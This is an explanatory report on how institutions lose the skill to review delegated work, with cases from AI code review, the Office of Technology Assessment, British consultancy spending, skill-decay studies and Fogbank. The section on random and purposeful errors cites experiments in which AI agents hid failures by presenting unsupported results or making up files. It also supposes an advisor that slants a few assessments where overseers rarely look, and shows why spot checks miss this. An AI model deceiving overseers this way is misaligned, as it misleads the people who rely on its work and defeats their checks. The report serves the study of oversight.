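*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can examine before they become part of the product. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the firm labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

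| Reviews at the firm | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of developers reviewing them only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Reviewers approved most of the extra pull requests without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

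The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Tests and AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the faults may not have appeared yet. The researchers note that their measures don't capture defects, outages or code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewers also learn from reading each other's code, so fewer comments could weaken the firm's expertise even if every change were sound.

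The firm's reviewers were still competent, but they had more to check than they could read. Work can go unchecked faster this way than through the loss of skill in the ratchet argument. A skill might take years to fade, whereas the share of reviews with comments nearly halved in little over a year. The effect on skill may come later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that supervising agents wears away the abilities supervision needs. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and experienced developers start to assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes the tests.

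People learned to judge search results and may adapt to overseeing agents too, but the paper identifies a real difference. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions for the user to authorise as they happen. The evidence that overseers review less is stronger than the evidence that they suffer lasting harm, which still comes mostly from self-reports and short studies.

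AI systems can do some of the checking. Anthropic estimated that if an automated Claude reviewer had read every change, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that skilled engineers had missed and that caused past incidents on its claude.ai service. It would still have missed about two-thirds of them. When one copy of a model reviews another's work, both may also miss the same errors because they had the same training.

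### Random errors and errors with a purpose

Spot checks work well against an honest advisor, whose mistakes are scattered. Bodkin and colleagues calculate for their own random audits that if 5% of the items are faulty, 45 checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one fault, and if 25% are faulty, 17 checks have a 99% chance. The ministry could have its last experienced analyst examine 45 of the advisor's 500 assessments each year and get a fair idea of how reliable the advisor is.

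An advisor whose errors serve its own aims, or its supplier's, has no reason to mislead the ministry about most subjects. Suppose it slants only two of its 500 assessments a year, the two that affect the supplier's business. A random sample of 45 would include at least one of them only about one time in six, and the other 498 would be accurate and add to the ministry's trust. The analyst would do better to pick the assessments where somebody stands to gain, but she has to know enough about the subject to guess who that might be.

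Comparing many assessments can reveal a slant. If an unbiased advisor made twenty mistakes about the neighbour's intentions, roughly ten should make the neighbour look more hostile than it was and ten less hostile. Seventeen or more would fall on the hostile side by chance only about once in 800 times. Such a result would not prove a hidden aim, because the advisor might have learned from alarmist sources. The ministry can count the mistakes only if someone recognises all twenty, and each may look defensible when read alone.

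The advisor might also adapt to the people checking it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites experiments in which AI agents hid failures from their users by presenting unsupported results or making up files. It warns that an agent could hide problems where it predicts an overseer is unlikely to look. A milder version could happen without any hidden aim. If developers train a system on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the system may learn to produce that kind of work whether or not it is right. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and does not claim to have observed it in full.

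A checker needs to be able to recognise a fault when she sees one to catch random errors. To catch a deliberate slant, she also needs a view of the subject that she formed without the advisor, such as a rough assessment she wrote before reading the draft.

### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, and stay alert to automation bias. They should also be able to disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system. The Act's high-risk rules have not yet taken effect.

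Article 26 also requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no examination or minimum standard for competence, and it doesn't require anyone to measure how overseers perform with the system switched off. Bodkin and colleagues observe that Article 14 leaves the required depth of understanding vague. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, adds that the Act largely assumes a stable relationship between human competence and what machines can do. The law can guarantee that overseers are able to stop the system, but not that they will know when to do so. *The oversight paradox* proposes requiring overseers to demonstrate that they can overrule the system.

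Regulators test or certify people in some other fields. Nuclear reactor operators in the United States must pass a licensing exam, and pilots face regular simulator checks. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these programs cover engineered systems whose principles are well understood, unlike those of AI models. American bank regulators have long expected banks to manage the risks of their mathematical models, but the 2026 revision of their guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI. The certificates that Anthropic and OpenAI hold under an international standard for managing AI cover the companies' processes, not their employees' understanding. Bodkin and colleagues found no published assurance scheme for the most advanced AI that makes continued development depend on evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building.

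One proposed check is the comprehension audit. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, much like a thesis defence. The contributors would have to explain the design and the reasons for it without AI help, but not why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can explain that. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they understood it.

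No company has yet shown that the scheme works. It rests on the hopeful assumption that people can thoroughly understand work they did not do, which audit results would help test. The researchers also expect people to check more carefully when they feel accountable, and cite a 1996 experiment that found this. But the Finnish accountants were legally responsible for the reports they stopped reading, so accountability probably works only when people face a realistic chance of being questioned.

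A simpler test is to plant known errors in the system's output and see whether the overseers catch them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this, among other measures. The test would show directly whether people can check the work, both those who still do it and those who gave it up. The paper warns that it is also a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge individual performance.

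The AI Act would probably not require the ministry to do anything like this. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not advice on foreign policy, and the Act exempts systems used only for national security. To find out whether its analysts could still judge the assessments they sign, the ministry would have to arrange the test itself.

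## What happened when governments lost their own analysts?

AI advisors are too new to show what happens to a ministry that has relied on one for twenty years. But governments have given up analysts before, usually to save money, and then had to take advice from people whose work they could not easily check. These cases show whether anyone noticed the loss and how long it took to repair. They reveal much less about how analysts' skills fade, because governments mostly lost expertise when politicians abolished the analysts' jobs or paid too little to fill them.

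### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s the US Congress voted on huge scientific programmes that the president's agencies had proposed, and it depended on those agencies for most of its expert advice. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. In 1972, Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" and needed their own advisers to help them "ask sharper questions".

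Members of Congress could not analyze new technologies themselves, and the people who did it for them had a stake in the conclusions. In 1972 Congress responded by creating the Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency that would study new technologies only for legislators. A ministry with a persuasive AI advisor could be in much the same position as Congress before it created the agency.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office could start a study only at the request of a committee chair, its own board or its director. Six senators and six representatives sat on the board, half from each party. The staff brought in many outside experts and wrote reports that set out the options without recommending one. Over two decades they produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents on subjects from energy to health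 care. The budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. The law limited the office to 143 employees, but official counts reached 210, which may have included contractors.

The office's independence mattered most when an agency was promoting its own project. In the 1980s its analysts doubted that President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles would work as claimed. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some staff of putting politics ahead of balanced analysis. The office's director asked three outside analysts to review the study, and they advised him not to withdraw it, although Heritage described the three as unsympathetic to missile defence. Few members of Congress could have settled the argument themselves, but the office gave them a second opinion.

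### Closing the office

The American Institute of Physics reported in 1995 that Republican leaders, after their party won control of Congress, wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on itself. The Office of Technology Assessment accounted for less than 1% of the $2.4 billion. Its critics also thought it was slow, because a study could take 18 months or more, and some still thought it was biased. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes John Gibbons, who had run the office for 14 years, on its closure: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one".

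The main argument for closing the office was that others could do the same work. Representative Ron Packard, who was in charge of the spending bill in the House, conceded that the office had "done a good job" but thought Congress could turn to its research service, its auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) or the National Academy of Sciences. But GAO's head, Charles Bowsher, said that taking on the extra work during severe cuts to his own agency was "not too feasible", the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. A Republican member, Amo Houghton, tried to save a smaller version of the office by moving it into the research service with 50 fewer jobs and about a third less money. The Senate's spending committee thought this would harm the research service, and the plan failed.

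Congress gave up its expertise through a political decision in a single budget, partly because members believed that a substitute already existed. The office's staff had not become any less skilled. An institution that buys an AI advisor could make the same kind of decision long before its own analysts' skills declined.

### What Congress used instead

Congress briefly turned to the National Academies more often, then went back to using them about as much as before. They were not a close substitute for its own analysts. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that the Academies usually try to agree on a recommendation, while many members of Congress want a trustworthy account of their options so they can choose for themselves.

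GAO began with a trial study in 2002 on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. By April 2020 it had published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. The old office had produced around 50 publications a year, though many were shorter papers.

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could have reopened the office at any time by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to restart it, but the final spending law did not include the money. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* attributes this largely to a review by the National Academy of Public Administration, which recommended strengthening the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service instead. Members of the review panel later explained that they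 had not evaluated a revival because Congress had chosen not to reopen the office for 25 years and they doubted that it would support a revived one for long.

The same review found that Congress had become worse at using advice from any source. The number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and the number of hearings by 63% between the Congress elected in 1978 and the one elected in 2014. A legislator with no knowledgeable staff may not know which study to ask for or how to use it. The review therefore also recommended helping committees recruit science advisers.

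The recovery was fairly quick once Congress decided to pay for it. GAO set up a science and technology team in January 2019 with 49 people and expected to have 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Of these, 42 had doctorates. The team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page briefings for members of Congress since 2019, and GAO believed it had "substantially closed" the gaps that the review had identified. GAO was judging its own work in a report to Congress, which funds it, but its staff and output did grow.

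The gap lasted about 25 years because Congress would not pay to fill it. Filling most of it took about six years. GAO could recruit microbiologists and aerospace engineers because universities and companies had kept training them.

The harm done by the gap is much harder to judge, because nobody can compare the laws Congress passed with those it would have passed had it kept the office. The harm would also consist mostly of questions that members did not think to ask, which are as hard to notice as the accounting entries that the Finnish firm's staff did not know about. The closure was public and its opponents protested loudly, yet its consequences were still hard to see. Step 3 of the ratchet argument, that the loss stays hidden while the system works, may therefore apply even when everyone knows the analysts have gone.

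### British departments and their consultants

Governments can also lose expertise by hiring consultants. A department hires them when it lacks a skill or has too few people to do a job. In principle, the consultants deliver their advice, the civil servants learn enough to carry on, and the contract ends.

The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found in *Lessons learned* (2025) that officials often do not learn from the consultants they hire. They tend to leave knowledge transfer until the end of a project, when both sides are already thinking about their next job, and then skip it or cut it short. Some consultants also want to protect their methods, and civil servants who have learned something may move to another post. Sian Jones, the director responsible for the audit, warned in *How can government get the best value from using consultants?* that departments "risk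 paying twice for the same advice".

Cuts to the civil service came before much of this dependence on consultants. In 2010 the UK government froze recruitment, restricted pay rises and limited what departments could spend on consultants. *Tackle surge in consultancy spend with better workforce planning, PAC tells departments* (Foster, 2016) reported that the 17 main departments cut their annual spending on consultants and temporary staff from £2.7 billion in 2009–10 to between £1 billion and £1.3 billion in 2014–15. But the National Audit Office's *Use of consultants and temporary staff* found that this spending had already risen by £400 million to £600 million since its low point in 2011–12, while departments were still cutting permanent staff. The auditors thought the earlier reduction looked short-term. Ministers had limited the use of consultants without keeping enough staff to do the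 work instead.

Departments told the auditors in 2025 that pay and hiring restrictions still made it hard to recruit and keep skilled staff, and that they sometimes used consultants to fill the gaps. In those cases departments lost the skill before they delegated the work, the reverse of the order in the ratchet argument. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government dependence on pricey consultants failing to get major projects on track* also describes the order the argument predicts, in which delegation comes first. The committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending, found that the government was often "too quick to spend money on consultants" for work that its own civil servants could do better. Civil servants who keep losing such work to consultants get less practice at it.

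Consultants take the experience they gain on the job with them when they leave, as a committee pointed out in a 2016 report summarised in Wired-Gov's *Government must bridge skills gap to cut staffing costs*. The committee also found that consultants and temporary staff can cost twice as much as permanent employees.

In May 2021 the government tried to keep more of this knowledge by opening an in-house consultancy, the Government Consulting Hub. Its 70 to 100 staff advised departments and ran an online platform where officials could reuse material from earlier projects. The hub covered its costs by charging the departments that used it. The Cabinet Office closed the hub and its platform in January 2023 as part of an effort to reduce the number of civil servants. Headcount targets include in-house advisers but not outside consultants, even if the consultants cost more.

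### A loss that nobody measures

The British government does not know exactly how much it spends on consultants. The National Audit Office compared four sources that officials use and found that the sources differ on both the total and the trend.

| Source | 2017–18 | 2022–23 | Change, before inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments' annual reports | £0.94bn | £1.34bn | +43% |
| Departments' returns to the Treasury | £1.33bn | £1.36bn | +2% |
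| Oxygen Finance, which sorts published invoices | £1.49bn | £1.68bn | +13% |
| Jaggaer, which uses internal purchasing data | £1.40bn | £2.23bn | +59% |

Consultancy spending either hardly changed or grew by more than half, depending on the source. Departments define consultancy differently, and a single contract may combine advice with routine work and temporary staff. The government has promised to halve its spending on consultants, but MPs on the Public Accounts Committee worry that departments could meet the target by relabelling contracts, according to Civil Service World's *MPs express doubts over plan to halve consultancy spend*.

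The missing information about skills matters more for the ratchet argument, because the government records what it spends on consultants but not how it uses them, so departments cannot see which skills they keep buying in. A department that hired outside experts to plan a digital project in 2016, 2019 and 2022 would have good reason to suspect that it could no longer plan one itself. Anyone who compared the three contracts could notice this, but no one is responsible for comparing them.

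### Does buying advice make a government worse at judging it?

The economist Mariana Mazzucato and her co-author Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that governments learn by doing things, so they lose a chance to learn each time they contract out a task. After enough contracting out, they argue, officials no longer know what good work looks like and cannot manage the contractors properly.

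Suppose a department hires a firm to design a new system for paying benefits. The department's staff sit in on the meetings but never have to decide how the system should handle someone whose income changes every week. When the contract comes up for renewal, the firm asks for £40 million for an upgrade, and nobody in the department can tell whether £15 million would be enough. The department may then hire a second firm to assess the first. This is step 2 of the ratchet argument, that checking work takes much the same skill as doing it, applied to a company instead of an AI.

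Britain's National Audit Office advises government departments to be an "intelligent client", meaning a buyer who knows enough to specify the work and hold the supplier to it, and warns them not to hire outsiders repeatedly for the same task.

Defenders of consultancy can reply that buying advice is often sensible. A department that needs a specialist in tunnel ventilation once in fifteen years would waste money by employing one permanently, and the specialist would get little practice. Consultants can also pass on what they know. The Health and Safety Executive lacked the staff and skills to set up a new building safety regulator alone, so it put consultants and civil servants into joint teams, and it regarded the result as a great success.

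In a 2025 survey by the National Audit Office, 86% of respondents described consultants' contribution as valuable. But only 48 people answered the question, and they worked in purchasing teams or were responsible for hiring consultants. Such a survey also can't refute Mazzucato and Collington, because officials who had lost the ability to judge advice might still be very happy with it.

Better evidence would compare organisations that use consultants more and less. In 2019 Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and colleagues did this with four years of data from 120 English hospital trusts, and found that higher spending on consultants went with lower efficiency on average. This counts against the claim that consultants usually pay for themselves. However, struggling hospitals may be more likely to hire consultants, and a less efficient hospital has not necessarily become a worse judge of advice.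 Giving the same flawed bid to officials who contract out a kind of work and officials who do it themselves, as in the planted-error test described earlier, would measure their judgement more directly.

### Taking the work back

The consultancy cases include one clear failure to stop relying on consultants and one apparent success. NHS Test and Trace, the body that ran England's Covid testing and contact tracing, promised to use fewer consultants, which meant recruiting civil servants to replace them. Computer Weekly reported that it ran 523 recruitment campaigns and that 37% of them appointed nobody. A shortage of civil servants with digital, data and project skills was one of the main reasons it could not do without consultants. But the government had built the organisation in a hurry during the pandemic, so most of the problem was that it had never had these skills, as with the Air France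 copilots at cruise altitude.

In 2023 the Australian government adopted a framework to "wind back excessive outsourcing" and repair the damage to public servants' skills. The framework defines core work that only public servants should do. If a department still needs consultants for core work, it must use the contract to build its own staff's knowledge. It must also publish what kinds of core work it contracts out. In 2024 the Australian public service had 18,747 more permanent staff than a year earlier and 2,285 fewer temporary ones.

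These figures are counts of jobs, and nobody has published tests of what the new staff can do. The increase may also include people doing work that consultants never did. Still, a government that said its outsourcing had gone too far began to reverse it within about a year. It could recruit because the skills still existed in the Australian labour market, including among the consultants. Anyone making the strongest form of the ratchet argument has to explain why an institution that had delegated to AI could not rebuild its staff the same way.

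### Fewer staff and more AI

The United States is cutting its civil service while its agencies quickly adopt AI. In August 2025 Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, said he expected about 300,000 of the government's 2.4 million employees to have left by the end of that year, most of them voluntarily. The Trump administration made the cuts as a matter of policy, not because analysts had lost skills to AI.

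Some cuts quickly proved to be mistakes. In February 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, dismissed up to 350 people and reversed nearly all of the dismissals within days. This was possible because the same people were still available and still had their expertise. An agency that discovers its mistake after five years has to hire and train new people.

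Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, almost 70% more than in 2024 and over six times as many as in 2023, according to FedScoop's *The government’s AI efficiency numbers look good. That should worry you*. The total doesn't show how much agencies depend on AI, because an agency could list a program that sorts mail and one that drafts policy advice as one use each, and only the second would take practice away from analysts.

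Jonathan Aberman, who wrote that article, expects smaller teams to accept AI output because they have no time to question it. In a second article, for Federal News Network, he adds that agencies using similar AI systems may start to think alike. Both predictions are plausible, and the first fits the software firm described earlier, where reviewers commented on a shrinking share of the code. But Aberman gives no data on how often officials defer to AI, and he runs a company and promotes his own measure of original thinking.

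GAO examined how the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration had been buying AI. GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* reports that GAO recommended they change their policies so that staff systematically collect and share what they learn from these purchases. An agency that doesn't share such lessons will be a poorer buyer than it could be, but this doesn't show that its staff can't judge the systems they have bought, or that they once could.

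GAO, which rebuilt much of Congress's scientific expertise, is under similar pressure. Its budget has been flat since 2024 while its costs have risen. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), Orice Williams Brown, GAO's acting head, asked for enough money to employ the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, 10.2% fewer than at the end of the 2024 financial year. She told senators that the agency would use more AI in its audits, which she expected to free people for "higher-order work".

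The much deeper cuts proposed for 2026 put an estimated 2,200 jobs at risk and threatened to end the technology assessments altogether, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*, but Congress kept the budget level. The expertise, which took six years to build, depends on a yearly vote, as it did in 1995. Any loss of staff so far is due to funding, and whether AI will weaken the skills of those who remain is still unknown.

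### What British civil servants saved

A British government trial gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant and reported that it saved each of them 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year. That figure comes from the participants' own estimates, and it doesn't show how they used the time. Officials would gain expertise if they used it to read the evidence behind a briefing, but might not if they used it to produce another AI-assisted briefing.

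If the estimate is right, the time adds up to the work of nearly 1,200 full-time employees. A finance ministry will naturally ask whether it can cut those jobs to save money. Dunton (2026) reports in *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’* that the British government expects digital technology and AI to save £45 billion a year, and that the National Audit Office has called for better workforce planning to secure these savings. A plan that counted the jobs AI could replace but ignored the skills people learn in them would repeat the error of the consultancy controls after 2010.

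### Šucha's warning about science advice

Vladimír Šucha, who used to run the European Commission's in-house science service, describes in *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* (2026) how an institution could lose its expertise by adopting AI to save time. In his account, AI does save time. Managers then see that fewer people could produce the same output, and they cut junior jobs first because AI matches junior work most easily. People learn judgement in those jobs, so the institution goes on producing briefings but eventually has too few people who could tell when one is wrong.

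He thinks institutions are more vulnerable than individuals because a person who relies too heavily on a tool can notice and stop, while an institution saves money by carrying on. A manager who automates a team meets this year's budget target, and nobody is responsible for whether the team could work without the system in five years. The British consultancy records support this part of his argument, since nobody was tracking the skills that departments repeatedly had to buy back.

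Šucha's main example is science advice, the work of turning research into something a minister can use. He considers AI safe for sorting through many studies and for forecasts that someone checks against reality every day. He does not trust it to draft the options in a minister's briefing, because the wording affects which policies the minister will consider, and no later event shows whether a missing option would have been better. A good adviser also knows which interest groups will quietly block a proposal, and may never have written that down.

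Suppose a minister asks how to reduce nitrate pollution in rivers. An AI system might offer a tax on fertiliser, stricter limits and a subsidy for buffer strips, each with accurate evidence. An experienced adviser who remembers that farmers' groups defeated the first two nine years ago might add a fourth option, paying a few hundred farms near the worst-affected rivers to change crops. Without her, the minister would have no reason to suspect that a fourth option existed.

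Šucha argues this without measurements of advisers' skills before and after AI. The earlier cases partly support him. Congress lost its analysts in one budget, as he warns can happen, and even when it was willing to rebuild, it needed several years, which fits his claim that lost judgement "cannot be summoned back on demand". But GAO and the Australian government both recovered staff by hiring, so the loss need not be permanent.

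Governments may find it harder to recover from dependence on AI than from dependence on consultants. Successive British governments have promised to use fewer consultants because they are expensive. An AI advisor that costs very little creates no such pressure, so a finance ministry would be more likely to oppose its withdrawal than to demand it. A department can also regain lost skills by hiring consultants as staff, but if a whole profession has relied on AI for a long time, there may be nobody with those skills left to recruit.

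## Can lost expertise be rebuilt, and how long does it take?

An institution that wants to take work back from an AI system can draw on the skill its staff still have or get it from elsewhere. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how much skill people keep by teaching them a task, leaving them without practice for days or months, and then testing them again.

### How fast people forget and relearn

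*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles on skill loss. It found almost no loss immediately after training, but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then did worse than about 92% of the group had done at the end of training.

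That figure is rough. Only three of the 178 results in the main analysis came from gaps of more than a year, and over half came from gaps of a week or less. The loss was also larger after one to two weeks (1.5) than after one to three months (0.65), probably because the studies used different tasks. Most of the data came from laboratories, where people often learn things they have no reason to remember.

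Skill at mental tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, faded more than skill at physical ones (1.15 against 0.75), which fits what happened to the pilots' navigation. People also lost about twice as much skill when test conditions differed from training conditions, although this comparison rests on only four results. A ministry that tests its analysts with a quiet exercise every spring may therefore overestimate how well they would do in a crisis.

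A newer analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), has much better data on long gaps. It draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports, but covers only skills with a physical component. People lost half of their training gains after about six and a half months when researchers measured accuracy, and after about 13 months when researchers measured speed. Well-learned skills can last longer. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, cites a study in which people who had thoroughly learned a tracking task could still do it after about 14 months.

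These numbers come from people who completely stopped using a skill. Arthur and colleagues even excluded studies in which people rehearsed the skill in their heads. An analyst who edits the advisor's drafts every day still rehearses part of her old job, so she may forget more slowly than the numbers suggest.

She would also probably relearn the rest faster than she first learned it. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, an earlier version of the 2025 analysis, points out that people in the field's oldest studies needed far fewer attempts to get back to their former level than they had needed to reach it. The advantage can last for decades. A psychologist who had learned sequences of words for his dissertation learned them again 67 years later. He did not recognise them, but he learned them much better in the original order than in a scrambled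 one.

Fast relearning can hide how much people have forgotten. In 122 of the results Tatel collected, people seemed to do better after a gap of more than a week than at the end of training. One of his explanations is that they relearned the skill during the test. For example, if a researcher averages ten golf putts, the later ones can make up for a terrible first attempt. Tatel notes that this kind of relearning wouldn't help a patient who needs resuscitation, because the first few chest compressions may decide whether the patient lives.

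The ministry's analysts can usually recover from a bad first draft. If a former analyst needs three weeks to get back into the work and the crisis lasts for months, the ministry will cope. But only people who once had the skill can return to it this quickly, so a new recruit will need the full training the veterans received.

### What factories forget

Organisations can also lose expertise when people leave or move to other work. Economists have tried to measure this loss in aircraft factories, because manufacturers record how much labour goes into each plane. Workers usually need less time per plane as they build more of them.

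In a study published in 2000, the economist Lanier Benkard examined the production of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Output fell sharply in the mid-1970s, and the amount of labour per plane went up, which should not happen if a factory only ever learns. Benkard explained this by treating the factory's experience as a stock that leaks:

experience next month = 0.96 × experience this month + planes built this month

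The factory loses about 4% of its experience every month. If it builds nothing, it keeps about 61% after a year and 38% after two.

Suppose a factory has built four planes a month for many years. Its stock of experience levels off at 100 planes' worth, where the 4% lost to forgetting each month equals the four planes it adds. Suppose too that labour per plane falls by 20% whenever experience doubles, an old rule of thumb in the industry. If the factory closes for two years, the first plane after it reopens will take about 37% more labour than the last one before it closed. After a year back at four planes a month, a plane will still take about 17% more labour than before the closure, and after two years about 9% more.

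In this model, stopping is expensive but the factory can always restart, partly because the formula reduces experience to a single number. It does not distinguish between a factory whose former mechanics live nearby and would come back, and one whose mechanics have all retired.

Some economists think Benkard's estimate is too high. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas. They found that costs at McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed rose slightly around each strike, then quickly returned to normal. They also built a model that included strikes, parts shortages and aircraft groundings, since airlines may demand parts from unfinished planes to repair grounded ones. The model closely matched the cost of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without any organisational forgetting,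 and much less of Lockheed's costs remained to be explained by forgetting.

Their result makes it likely that Benkard's 4% a month is an overestimate. But a strike is short, supervisors and managers kept the production line going during it, and the workers came back afterwards. The strikes therefore show that a factory recovers quickly when the people who know the work are still there. Recovery would be much harder for the ministry if most of its analysts had retired.

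### Making Fogbank again

The US government faced the harder version of the problem with Fogbank, a material it needed to refurbish the W76 nuclear warhead. Fogbank's composition and function are secret, but the history of the delay it caused is public.

The United States made W76 warheads between 1978 and 1987, and in 2000 it began a programme to extend the life of some of them. By then the plant that had made Fogbank, a material used in the warheads, had closed. According to Desmond (2016), in *Chasing Fogbank*, the documents describing how to make the material were lost or incomplete.

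GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the programme, knew it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank and listed this among the programme's highest risks. The agency planned to build a new plant early enough to fix any problems, to practise in an existing pilot plant in the meantime, and to consider developing a substitute.

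The plan was sensible, but the agency did not carry it out properly. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of an unrealistic schedule and disagreements about safety rules. The W76 programme manager had no authority over the construction schedule. The agency did not use the pilot plant as planned and developed a cheaper, simpler substitute only late in the project.

In March 2007, engineers thought they had found a way to make Fogbank, but final tests showed problems with the material, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. The agency made the work a top priority that September and found a workable process about a year later. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late, and GAO put the cost of dealing with the production problems at $69 million.

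The agency called the episode an example of "lost knowledge". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which was arguing against a senator who wanted new weapons facilities, replied that poor planning was at least as much to blame as the lack of trained staff. The agency's earlier refurbishment of the W87 warhead supports this view. That project went more than $300 million over budget and about two years over schedule, and GAO traced many of the problems to weak management and unclear leadership. Since those problems arose without a lost material to rediscover, the agency would probably have struggled with Fogbank even if it had kept better records.

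Still, the agency only needed a plan because it had lost expertise. If experienced workers had kept making the material, a late building would have mattered much less. Lost skill and bad management also make each other worse, because an organisation that has to experiment needs spare time in its schedule, and managers who have never done the work are likely to underestimate how much it needs.

The Finnish accounting firm found out what expertise it had lost only after it switched systems, while the weapons agency knew beforehand and was still late. An institution can measure its skills and record the risk of losing them, but still fail to rebuild them if nobody has the authority and money to do it.

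### Can a technology be uninvented?

Five years before the W76 programme began, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh argued that something like this could happen to nuclear weapons in general. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they used the history of the weapons and designers' recollections to show how much of the craft depends on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped working and no new generation learned from them, the weapons would in an important sense have been "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

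An article in The Independent about the argument added that without a teacher, even an experienced scientist may need a long period of trial and error, as Fogbank's makers did.

But Fogbank is also evidence against a strong reading of the word "uninvented", since the agency made the material again, with a tentative process in 2007 and a working one in 2008. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves qualified the word, because people would still know that it could be done. That knowledge makes a second invention easier than the first.

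Scientists at the weapons laboratories had worried about the same loss. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that they were recording the detailed know-how of nuclear weapons in an archive called the Knowledge Preservation Project, because they feared the country might otherwise be unable to maintain its weapons in 10 or 20 years. The trouble with Fogbank began well within that period. An archive holds only what people think to write down and have time to describe, and an organisation finds out what is missing only when somebody tries to use it.

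A government that wanted to give up nuclear weapons permanently would want lost expertise to be hard to rebuild. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, alongside dismantling materials and institutions and changing how people talk about the weapons. Ritchie's argument implies that losing skills is rarely enough by itself to prevent rearmament.

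### The Navy goes back to the stars

The US Navy's return to celestial navigation was much easier. A navigator measures the height of stars or the sun above the horizon with a sextant, notes the exact time, and uses printed tables to work out the ship's position. GPS made this seem unnecessary, and the US Naval Academy dropped it from its required curriculum in the late 1990s. The Navy later stopped teaching it to other sailors.

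The US Navy began teaching celestial navigation to ships' navigators again in 2011, and the Naval Academy resumed teaching it to future officers in 2015. The main reason was that an enemy might jam or hack GPS, leaving ships with no independent way to find their position.

Celestial navigation had never died out. Officers who had learned it before the Navy cut the training were still serving or had only recently retired. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had continued to teach it, and international rules still required merchant officers to learn it. The US Naval Observatory and its British counterpart had kept publishing the yearly almanac of star and sun positions. The Navy could therefore find teachers, textbooks and up-to-date tables.

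The method is also unusually easy to relearn. A textbook can describe the measurements and calculations completely, though getting a steady reading from a moving deck takes practice. A student can check the answer against GPS within seconds.

Midshipmen in the first reinstated classes received only a few hours of instruction, so the Navy restored basic familiarity with the method more than the skill of an experienced navigator. Nobody has published a test of how well these officers could navigate across an ocean without GPS. But the Navy kept using GPS while it taught them, so it could rebuild the skill without its navigation getting worse in the meantime.

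### Companies that took work back from AI

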